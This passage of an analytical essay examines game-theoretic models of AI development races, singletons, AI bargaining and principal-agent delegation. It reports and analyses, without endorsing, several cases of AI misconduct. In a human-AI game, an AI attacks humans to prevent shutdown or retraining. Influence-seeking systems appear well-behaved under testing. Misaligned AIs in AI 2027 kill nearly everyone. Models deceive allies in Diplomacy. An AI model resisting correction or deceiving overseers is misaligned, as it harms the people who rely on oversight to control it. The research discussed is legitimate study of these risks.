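Suppose that µ = 2, *e* = 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of information was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to develop.

Suppose five teams have all chosen the same safety level *s*, and one of them considers cutting it by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.005 × *s*. But in the one race in five that it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, an expected loss of 0.002. At full safety the gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts, and so do the others. They stop when 0.005 × *s* = 0.002, which gives *s* = 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster.

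With two teams, each would have won half the time anyway, so the expected loss from the same cut is 0.005. Even at full safety, the gain from cutting is no larger than that, so neither team cuts and the risk is zero. In general, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1. When there are many teams, each will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less to gain from being careful.

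Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Knowing more about capabilities is harmful because it lets a team see when taking risks would be to its advantage. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. With five teams and full enmity (*e* = 1), a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2. Less capable teams choose less safety, and sometimes all the teams have low capability.

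When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and sets its safety at 0.5. The second team can win by setting its own safety just below 0.2, and an almost 20% chance of success is better than getting nothing if the leader wins. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3, so it wins with a 70% chance of disaster. With µ = 2, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five.

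Both findings have exceptions. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes the race safer because the best team is less likely to be weak. At µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The paper's abstract also overstates how steadily the danger rises with knowledge. At µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 78% when two teams know only their own capability, but 67% when they know both. In this game, the risk when teams know neither capability is never higher than in either of those cases.

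Halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk for five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, sharing discoveries, favouring technical approaches in which recklessness helps least, and encouraging teams to merge.

The game shows what makes a race like that of the two hurried projects more or less dangerous. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows µ and the game assumes that every team hates every other equally and chooses its level of safety only once.

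### One AI at the end of the race

The agents in this game are all human teams. The AI has no preferences and makes no choices. The model represents it as a probability, 1 − *s*, that something goes badly wrong. The same equations could describe a race to build a new kind of reactor, and Armstrong and colleagues say the model applies to other technology races.

They cite Omohundro's paper on AI drives and an earlier paper by Yudkowsky for the claim that the product could be so dangerous. They also assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, which makes the race worth winning and the losers' systems irrelevant. The game takes both premises as given. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, points out a third premise, that a disaster hits all firms equally, since each of them then gets 0.

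The number of developers can differ from the number of AIs. In *Racing to the Precipice*, there can be five or fifty developers but only one AI. A single company can also run millions of copies of a model, or several models with different goals.

Changing the rules shows how much the number of AIs matters. Suppose the five teams with *s* = 0.4 all release their systems, each system fails independently, and any failure is a disaster. The chance that all five are safe is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the risk is 99%, against 60% when only the winner's system counts. Teams would choose different safety levels under these rules, so 99% is not the equilibrium risk. But the race in the 2013 paper ends when the first AI appears, which leaves out every danger that comes from having many AIs.

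The paper is therefore only a partial counterexample. Like the example of the two projects, it shows that rational-choice tools don't require a single decision-maker. But someone who claims only that the tools favour a picture of one dangerous machine could accept the paper's whole model, in which several developers compete but one badly built AI does the damage.

### States in place of teams

Researchers still cite the 2013 game as a reference point, as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Many later models replace the teams with states, and some reach a bleaker result. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the catastrophe might be.

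A shared loss can fail to deter anyone. Suppose that whoever deploys first gains 10, and that any deployment has a 10% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses *D*. A developer who is sure that its rival will deploy tomorrow expects to lose 0.1 × *D* whether or not it deploys today, so deploying today leaves it better off by 10, however large *D* is. This no longer holds if waiting would make the rival wait too.

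Katzke and Futerman (2024) built their case in *The Manhattan Trap* on that last possibility. They adopted the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. These people assume that ASI gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argued that on these assumptions racing is likely to cause a war, a loss of control over the ASI, or the end of democracy in the winning state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly grants key parts of the worldview of people who favor racing, and finds severe problems with racing anyway.

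Katzke and Futerman call the result a *trust dilemma*. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table would give the lone racer 0, but then holding back would always be best, which contradicts their text.) A state does better to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, since 10 beats 2, and to race if it expects its rival to race, since 1 beats 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, while a prisoner's dilemma has only the second.

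A state needs little trust in its rival to hold back. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a state should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above one half.

This result depends on setting the payoff for racing alone at 2. A government confident that it could win quickly, control its ASI and survive politically would value racing alone at more than 10, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general. They argue that it is more likely on the racers' own premises, because an ASI that overcomes every rival must improve so fast that methods for controlling it can't keep up. That is a good reply to someone who accepts a very fast takeoff, but it has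 less force against someone who expects a state to win by a long, steady lead. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals would see such a lead coming and steal the technology or attack.

They make a stronger assumption about the number of AIs than the 2013 paper does. The winning ASI must be able to defeat the other states' militaries, their AI systems, and any plausible coalition of the two. Other AIs exist in their scenario, but none matters. Yet of the three dangers they describe, only loss of control requires the ASI to misbehave. War comes from frightened governments, and the threat to democracy comes from the few people who command an obedient ASI.

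*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, also has states as its players, but relies on threats more than trust. It describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, they sabotage its project, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its datacentres, and the threat of this should deter any state from trying.

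Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, giving up the attempt is worth 0, and a sabotaged project is worth −20. If rivals would sabotage the project nine times in ten, the attempt is worth 10 − 18 = −8, and the state is better off not trying. If they would succeed only half the time, the attempt is worth 50 − 10 = 40. The threat therefore has to be close to reliable, and whether it is remains in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers to David Abecassis of MIRI, who set out what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence.

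Hendrycks and colleagues don't settle on one number of AIs, but their main route to superintelligence involves many. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times a human's pace. Together, the copies would match about a million human researchers if their work simply added up. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly replace the older idea of a single AI editing itself with many AIs designing the next generation together, and they expect people who start this process at full speed to lose control of it.

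They also describe a loss of control with no decisive moment, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another because those that refuse fall behind. Elsewhere they warn that letting "just one powerful AI system" loose might be enough. The paper therefore covers many AI researchers, a gradual handover to automation and a single escaped system. Its unifying assumption is that there are several rival states, which is what "Multipolar" refers to in the name of its approach, the Multipolar Strategy.

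### When the AI is a player

In these race models, the AI is something that the players build, fear or sabotage. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote "The Polarity Problem", make the AI a player. They believe theirs is the first formal game between humans and AGIs.

The model covers AIs that have partly different goals from ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful. Owners can switch off weaker systems, and much stronger ones may have nothing to fear from us. In between, each side can *attack* or *ignore* the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have other goals. For the AI, it means permanently stopping humans from interfering. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

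| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1000, though both would have had 3000 in peace. The payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma reflect the assumptions that a successful attacker captures most of what the loser had, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that a fight destroys a good deal of value.

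Salib and Goldstein trace these incentives partly to present law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. An owner who can replace a partly misaligned system with a better one has a strong reason to do so, and the system has reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI for bad behaviour does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off.

They first test a right not to be deleted, which still lets humans make the AI work for them. If they do, humans get 3500 and the AI gets 1500. The AI now obeys, since it would get only 1000 from fighting, and humans exploit it, since they would get only 3000 from leaving it alone. This peace is fragile. If the gain from a one-sided attack is 3999 instead of 5000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1000 to make it obey, leaving themselves less than 2999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, but it would attack.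 Humans could also withdraw the right later, and the AI knows that.

Their remedy is to let AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to fight would be worthless, since the winner of a fight would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than a successful attack is worth, so both sides have a reason to keep trading.

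Contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into the kind of trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Salib and Goldstein sometimes write as though contracts make cooperation the dominant strategy, but in their final table a side that trades with an attacker still gets 0 and a side that attacks an attacker still gets 1,000, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If trade is worth 6,000 in all, it is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade peacefully. At 14,000, or about 4,700 deals, a chance above 10% is enough.

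They also leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. That isn't true if the gains are fixed. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth only 3,000 in total, so attacking for 5,000 is better however long trade might last. A 0.1% chance per deal that trade will break down has the same effect. The argument could still hold if gains grow over time, and Salib and Goldstein do expect trade to create more and more value.

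Human history and experiments offer some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible among people, but they are weak evidence about trade with a partner whose power may be growing quickly. Humans who expect an AI to overtake them have a reason to strike while they can, and an AI that expects to overtake them has less to lose by ending the trade later.

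The danger in this game comes from how two agents respond to each other, and humans may well strike first. But Salib and Goldstein again fix the number of agents, treating all AIs as one player and all humans as another, as theorists of war do with nations. In a footnote, they suggest this may not be a simplification for AIs, because millions of copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act as one decision-maker, and the first AGI might draw investment away from any others.

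The human side is harder to treat as a single player. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company that shuts down an AI keeps the benefit, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. A single player representing all humans would weigh both, so a company might attack where that player would trade.

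## When many agents come to act as one

Salib and Goldstein treated all AIs as one player partly because copies with the same goals might act together. Other writers had already studied how multiple agents could become one, and some hoped it would happen. Those who did had started by considering competition among many minds, concluded that it was dangerous, and proposed a single decision-maker as a solution.

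Bostrom described the danger in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined future minds, some of which spend part of their resources on humour, music and friendship while others put everything into growth. Under free competition, the second kind crowds out the first. The result might be a population that works without joy, or an economy in which specialised modules do every task and nobody is conscious.

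A small difference in growth rates is enough. Suppose the growth-minded grow by 10% a year and the others by 9%, and the groups start out equal in size. After a century the first group is 2.5 times as large as the second. After five centuries it is 96 times as large, and the others make up about 1% of the population.

Taxing the growth-minded and subsidising the others could equalise the two rates, but only if nobody can escape the tax, because an untaxed colony would outgrow everyone else. Bostrom therefore argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss.

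### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the coordinator the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

A singleton does not need a ruler. Bostrom thought that all advanced cultures might come to share the same values, or that a moral code might enforce itself by requiring its followers to favour one another. Suppose an agent loses 2 by following the code and gains 10 from other followers' favours if everyone follows it, or proportionally less if fewer do. Once more than a fifth of agents follow the code, the rest have a selfish reason to join. This is an equilibrium among many agents, but Bostrom counts it as a singleton if the code is strict enough to make the whole society's behaviour goal-directed.

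He also wrote that a singleton may contain a huge variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. According to the EA Forum wiki, humanity must behave "roughly like a coherent agent" to be a singleton. Its members can still disagree, but they need some procedure for turning their many preferences into consistent choices.

Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races, prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and redirect evolution, but that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. A bad singleton would not lose people and influence to its neighbours, as a badly governed state does today, because it would have none. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and cited the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence, since every step so far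 has left several rivals at the top.

### Copies that would die for each other

The simplest way for many agents to come to act as one is to share values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition among emulated minds would by itself produce superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

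An emulation's readiness to be deleted has commercial value. People work much better at some times than at others, and the owner can save a copy of an emulation's state at its best moment. The owner can then run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterward, which frees the hardware for the next one. Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist both practices.

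He did not think such people would be hard to find. In a survey of philosophers, over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for their country. Even an emulation that cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them care about one another, because if she values two copies equally, she does best when each also values the other.

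Competition would then drive out ordinary emulations. Suppose the price of hardware has risen until an ordinary emulation spends its whole wage of 20 on running itself. A lineage that gets 5% more work out of the same machine can offer 21 for it, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run. The lineage could also limit its numbers to keep its earnings up, without the courts that Hanson's copy families might need to enforce such a limit.

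Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers that can each destroy the other by striking first, where the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own people. For people who value their own lives, this is a disaster. A superorganism that lost 90% of its members could restore them with a little over three doublings, and he thought an emulation economy might double within weeks. Two powers with the same weapons and the same odds can therefore choose differently if only one of them counts as a single agent.

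This makes a global takeover by emulations with bad values easier. Shulman thought it also made worldwide agreement easier, because rival superorganisms could send joint teams to inspect each other. Each team would contain copies from every party to the treaty, running inside a program whose code everyone can read. The copies could send only short, public messages, and they would regularly return to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take secrets home. Scaling up this arrangement could join many superorganisms into one singleton. Shulman applied the evolutionary argument to intelligent programs in general in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Oxford Martin School, 2010), the abstract of a talk he gave that January.

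Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that sharing values on a large scale takes a lot of resources. A brain has more unified values than a family, and a firm more than a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and finding and removing the resulting differences in values may take more effort than the unity justifies. Copies that keep returning to one saved state also learn less. If a thousand of them spend a year at a thousand different jobs, there may be no known way to merge what they learned into one mind. He argued that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains, so Shulman had shown at most that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours.

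Hanson's pattern comes from species and firms, which cannot copy a loyal member, whereas Shulman's argument depends on that ability. The point about learning is stronger. Shulman allowed for saving new states after training, but that keeps one lineage up to date in one job and doesn't combine the skills of many. How large a superorganism could grow depends on how much is lost by not combining them, and neither Hanson nor Shulman estimated that loss.

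### The multipolar chapter and the Gardener

A chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what happens if no project wins the first race. Much of it extends Hanson's economics of cheap minds. Bostrom compared human workers with horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, after tractors and cars took over their work. He then considered whether a world with many powers would stay that way. According to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary, he discussed how a second technological transition could give one power a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The other routes to a single power he discussed were economies of scale in superorganisms and unification by treaty, which could spare the parties wars and arms races.

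A few weeks after the book appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) took up this concern in *Meditations on Moloch*, which became one of the most widely read essays in the rationalist community. He named competition that nobody controls after Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice. The essay describes *multipolar traps*, in which anyone who gives up something valuable gains an edge, so everyone else has to give it up too.

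One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If all farms filter, each earns $700. If one farm switches its filter off, it earns $999 and the others drop to $699. Whatever the other farms do, a farm earns $299 more by switching its filter off, so in equilibrium nobody filters and everyone earns nothing.

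Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* collects Alexander's other cases, which include arms races, families that need two incomes because other families have them, and politicians who are afraid to shorten prison terms. He identified four things that restrain such competition: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that competitors often win by serving customers, and coordination. He expected technology to weaken the first three.

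On coordination, Alexander wrote that a society with perfect central control risks producing a Stalin, while one with no control falls into every trap, and he called this a really hard problem. Yet in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, he concluded that the only way out is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". Carlsmith reads this as a call for a singleton, a single agent in control, and says Alexander seems willing to run much of the risk of a Stalin. He adds that the conclusion depends on empirical questions, such as how badly goodness does in competition and how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate.

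Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander assumes entirely selfish behaviour, and that 95% selfishness would change the outcome. In Alexander's lake example, a farmer who puts 5% of the weight on everybody else's income still switches off the filter, because the harm to others counts for about $50 and the private gain for about $284. The weight on others would have to reach about 23% to change the decision, though less might be enough where the private gain is smaller.

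The essay assumes, less plausibly, that only a ruler can end the competition. Several powers could also end it by enforcing a treaty on one another. So could defences strong enough that nobody needs to match a ruthless neighbour to survive.

There is now some experimental evidence for the trap itself. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects the essay with a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, who trained small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were other language models, so the figures are little evidence of how well lying works on people.

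### How a bargain produces a single utility function

Agents with different values can also agree to act as one. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if the members' preferences and the group's own all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

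A bargain is *efficient* if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. A related result is that, if the parties may also agree to lotteries, every efficient bargain maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose two AIs share a budget and have three options.

| Option | Value to A | Value to B | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
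|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Archive | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Shared site | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The pair builds the shared site if the weights are equal, and the telescope if A's utility has a weight of 0.7. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell the pair from a single agent with one utility function. If the shared site were worth only 4 to each AI, no weights would select it. Agreeing on it would be inefficient, because a coin toss between the telescope and the archive would give each AI an expected 5.

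The theorems do not explain where the weights come from. In practice, they depend on what each side could get without a deal. If A could get 7 by fighting and B could get nothing, A refuses the shared site but accepts a lottery with a quarter chance of the telescope and a three-quarters chance of the shared site, which is worth 7 to A and 4.5 to B. That lottery maximises the weighted sum when A's weight is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. The weights also depend on the utility scales. If B's utilities are multiplied by ten, its weight must fall to a tenth of its previous value for the choices to stay the same. Wentworth and Lorell's committee, whose members sign contracts before a coin toss, is an instance of the theorems' result.

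Harsanyi's group shares one set of probabilities. In 2017 the mathematician Andrew Critch asked what bargain is efficient when the parties hold different beliefs. He found that the weights shift over time towards whoever predicted events better. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each want the whole of a prize. A thinks it 80% likely that a new mine contains copper, and B thinks it 20% likely. An equal split is worth 0.5 to each. A contract that gives everything to A if there is copper and everything to B if there is none is worth 0.8 to each by its own estimate, so both prefer it. If copper turns up, the equal starting weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After a second success of the same kind they are about 0.94 and 0.06. A merger between equals can thus end up serving mostly one party's values, under terms that both accepted at the start.

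### Programs that read each other

Such a bargain is useless unless the parties keep it. Programs can secure it by reading each other's code, which people cannot do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this in 2004 under the name *program equilibrium*. In the earlier example, two rival AI projects earn 3 each if both take care and 1 each if both hurry. Each owner now submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. One such program takes care if the other's text is identical to its own, and hurries otherwise. If both owners submit it, both earn 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other's program hurries and the first owner earns at most 1. Taking care is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and no court enforces the bargain.

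Cooperation under this approach requires identical programs, so two that differ in a single comment would defect against each other. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (2014), a MIRI paper by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, replaced text matching with mathematical proof. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

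Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they might seem stuck, each waiting for the other. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make it true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so the statement is provable and both cooperate. This works even when two teams wrote their FairBots separately and in different styles. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which misses a chance to exploit it, so the paper introduced PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against such a program.

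These results show that cooperation is possible, but it isn't inevitable, because two programs that always hurry are also in equilibrium. The proofs also require extensive or unlimited searching, and short programs whose behaviour someone can reason about. A modern language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can currently prove in this way how it will treat a rival. Each side must also be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run.

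### Where bargains break down

Equally standard theorems give reasons to expect that many agents will fail to act as one. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, prevent any single member from dictating the result, and rank any two options based only on how members rank those two.

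Majority voting can give a group circular preferences even when each member's ranking is consistent. For example, one AI might rank a telescope first, an archive second and a shared site third. A second ranks the archive first, the shared site second and the telescope third, and a third ranks the shared site first, the telescope second and the archive third. Two of the three then prefer the telescope to the archive, two prefer the archive to the shared site, and two prefer the shared site to the telescope. The group has the same problem as Omohundro's driver, who keeps paying for fuel to travel between three cities.

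Arrow's theorem is compatible with Harsanyi's because Harsanyi's weighted sum uses the strength of members' preferences, on scales that the weights make comparable, while Arrow's rules use only rankings. Two AIs negotiating a merger can agree on weights for that merger. Arrow's result is a greater obstacle for Alexander's Gardener or a world constitution, which would need a rule that works for any population.

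The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight. Suppose two powers, A and B, dispute something worth 100. A would win a war 70% of the time, and war costs each side 10. A expects 60 from fighting and B expects 20, so any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both.

Fearon's first explanation for war is private information. If B thinks that A would win only 40% of the time, B expects 50 from war and won't let A have more than 50. A could say that it is stronger, but it would say so even if it were weak. The second explanation is that promises may not be binding. Suppose A will grow until it would win 95% of the time. B's expected gain from a later war would then be 5 − 10 = −5, so A could demand everything. B therefore does better to fight now, with an expected gain of 20, unless A can commit in advance not to use its later strength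 this way. Fearon thought the third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, was less important, since side payments or lotteries usually solve that problem. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relied on much the same reasons as the first two when they assumed that rival AGIs would not bargain.

Readable code could address the first two problems by revealing a rival's intentions and holding it to a promise. But it would not reveal a hidden datacentre, and a rapidly improving rival may soon run different code.

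In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed how much private information can limit trade. A seller and a buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism achieves this if both take part willingly, both report honestly out of self-interest, and nobody outside adds money. Under these conditions, the best mechanism trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

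One simple auction reaches that limit. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of her value plus 1/12, and the seller asks two thirds of his value plus 1/4. If the object is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, she offers about 0.48 and he asks about 0.52, so they don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale at 0.5.

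Perfect trade would yield an average gain of 1/6, and the best mechanism yields 9/64, or about 84% of that. It achieves this even though trade takes place 28% of the time instead of 50%, because the missed deals are the small ones. For two AIs negotiating a merger, the loss could be far larger, since failure may mean war instead of an unsold object.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, the bargain succeeds. The leading American and Chinese AIs both have goals that their makers did not intend. Their governments, close to war, accept a peace plan that the AIs devised. Under the plan, a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1 will replace both systems. The countries swap their old hardware at the same pace for chips that run only Consensus-1, so neither gains by backing out halfway.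 The humans expect Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty, but it is built to pursue a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and it later kills nearly everyone.

In the terms of Harsanyi's theorem, the successor maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which two AIs have positive weights and humans have none, because humans took no part in the real negotiation. In the other ending, the American AI is under human control and much stronger than its Chinese counterpart. The two make a deal that gives the American AI most of the resources of space and the Chinese AI the rest, which is how weights should respond to bargaining power.

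Gradually replacing the hardware is a sensible answer to Fearon's commitment problem. The scenario gives less reason to think that the AIs could verify each other's values or that neither was hiding anything, and it largely assumes that superintelligence would solve both problems. It illustrates how a world that starts out multipolar could end up with a single dangerous AI, but it isn't evidence that this would happen.

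### Do AI agents keep their bargains?

Tests so far involve much weaker systems and much smaller deals. In June 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every reported on language models playing Diplomacy, a board game whose rules don't enforce alliances between players. OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its allies. In one game it persuaded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to abandon an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the game did not allow, and then eliminated Claude. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so this shows what a model will do when breaking a promise helps it win.

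CooperBench, a benchmark that Arpandeep Khatua and colleagues published in January 2026, removes that incentive. Two coding agents each add a feature to the same software and can send each other messages. On more than 600 such tasks, pairs succeeded about 30% less often than one agent doing both jobs. Agents sent vague or badly timed messages, misjudged their partner's plans, and broke commitments. They had no reason to cheat, so they seem to have failed because they weren't competent enough at working together, and newer models may already do better.

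Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ran the test closest to Tennenholtz's theory. They had language models play games by submitting programs that could read each other's code. Some of the programs cooperated and others were deceptive. Deception was still possible because an agent can read a program and fail to work out what it will do.

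## Delegation, competition and agent markets, 2018 to 2026

Someone who delegates work to an AI can read the instructions and look at the result, yet may still misjudge what the AI will do in between. Economists study such relationships with principal–agent models, in which a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent* who knows things the principal doesn't and wants something different. The usual model has one principal and one agent. In 2019, two people who both expected there to be many AI systems disagreed about this model.

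### Failure without a takeover

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the FairBot paper, thought that an AI catastrophe would probably not look like a powerful, malicious system taking its makers by surprise. His *What failure looks like* (2019) described a different picture in two parts.

The first part of Christiano's argument concerns goals that people can measure. A system can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice because his vote provides feedback, but it can't learn that way to help him decide whether Alice would be good for the society he wants, because nobody can score the answer. Christiano expected companies and governments to hand more and more work to systems that optimise a measurable stand-in. A police force aiming to reduce complaints, for example, would eventually hide its failures and suppress the complaints. People would get richer for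 a while, any state that slowed down would fall behind, and people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

The second part describes influence-seeking systems. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and such a system will score well as long as doing so increases its influence. Tests for good behaviour then reward it for appearing to behave well. These systems would be useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack set off a chain of failures too large for people to recover from.

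Christiano's story contains millions of optimisers, but he didn't think the number was essential. He wrote that the concern was the same whether the reasoning took place inside one computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents". He assumed progress would be slow enough for AI to spread widely, but he expected the same basic problems to occur inside a single laboratory if takeoff were fast enough. The number of agents therefore depended on takeoff speed, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2008.

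### What an agent can charge

Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) argues that the slower disaster Christiano described does not fit what economists know about agents. Hanson had earlier objected to Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden takeover because it did not fit what economists know about growth.

An agent whose effort is hard to observe can earn more than the work costs it. Suppose a company gains 100 if a project succeeds. Working costs the agent 10 in effort and gives a 90% chance of success, while shirking costs nothing and gives a 50% chance. If the company could observe the agent's effort, it would pay 10 for the work. If it sees only the result and can't impose fines, it has to offer a bonus *b* for success. Working is worth 0.9*b* − 10 to the agent and shirking is worth 0.5*b*, so *b* must be at least 25. The agent then expects to be paid 22.5, which is 12.5 more than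 its effort costs, and economists call this extra an *agency rent*. The company expects to keep 67.5, more than the 50 it would expect without a bonus.

Hanson accepted that AIs might earn such rents, but he expected the rents to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If everything in the example doubled, the agent's rent would be 25 and the company's share would be 135. He read Christiano's scenario as requiring rents and losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people ended up far worse off than before. He knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported this.

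Economists have found that delegation works less well when the agent's actions are harder to see, results are noisier, agents are harder to replace, and agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found the same for cleverer agents. Most of their models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and the agent's rents are usually modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that choosing more capable people would, on average, leave the child worse off.

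Edward V of England was exactly that age, twelve, when he came to the throne in 1483, and within three months his uncle Richard, who held the office of protector, had taken it from him. One case is weak evidence about the average. But Richard gained by using his position to take the kingdom, rather than by overcharging for his services, and a model of effort and bonuses leaves out that kind of gain.

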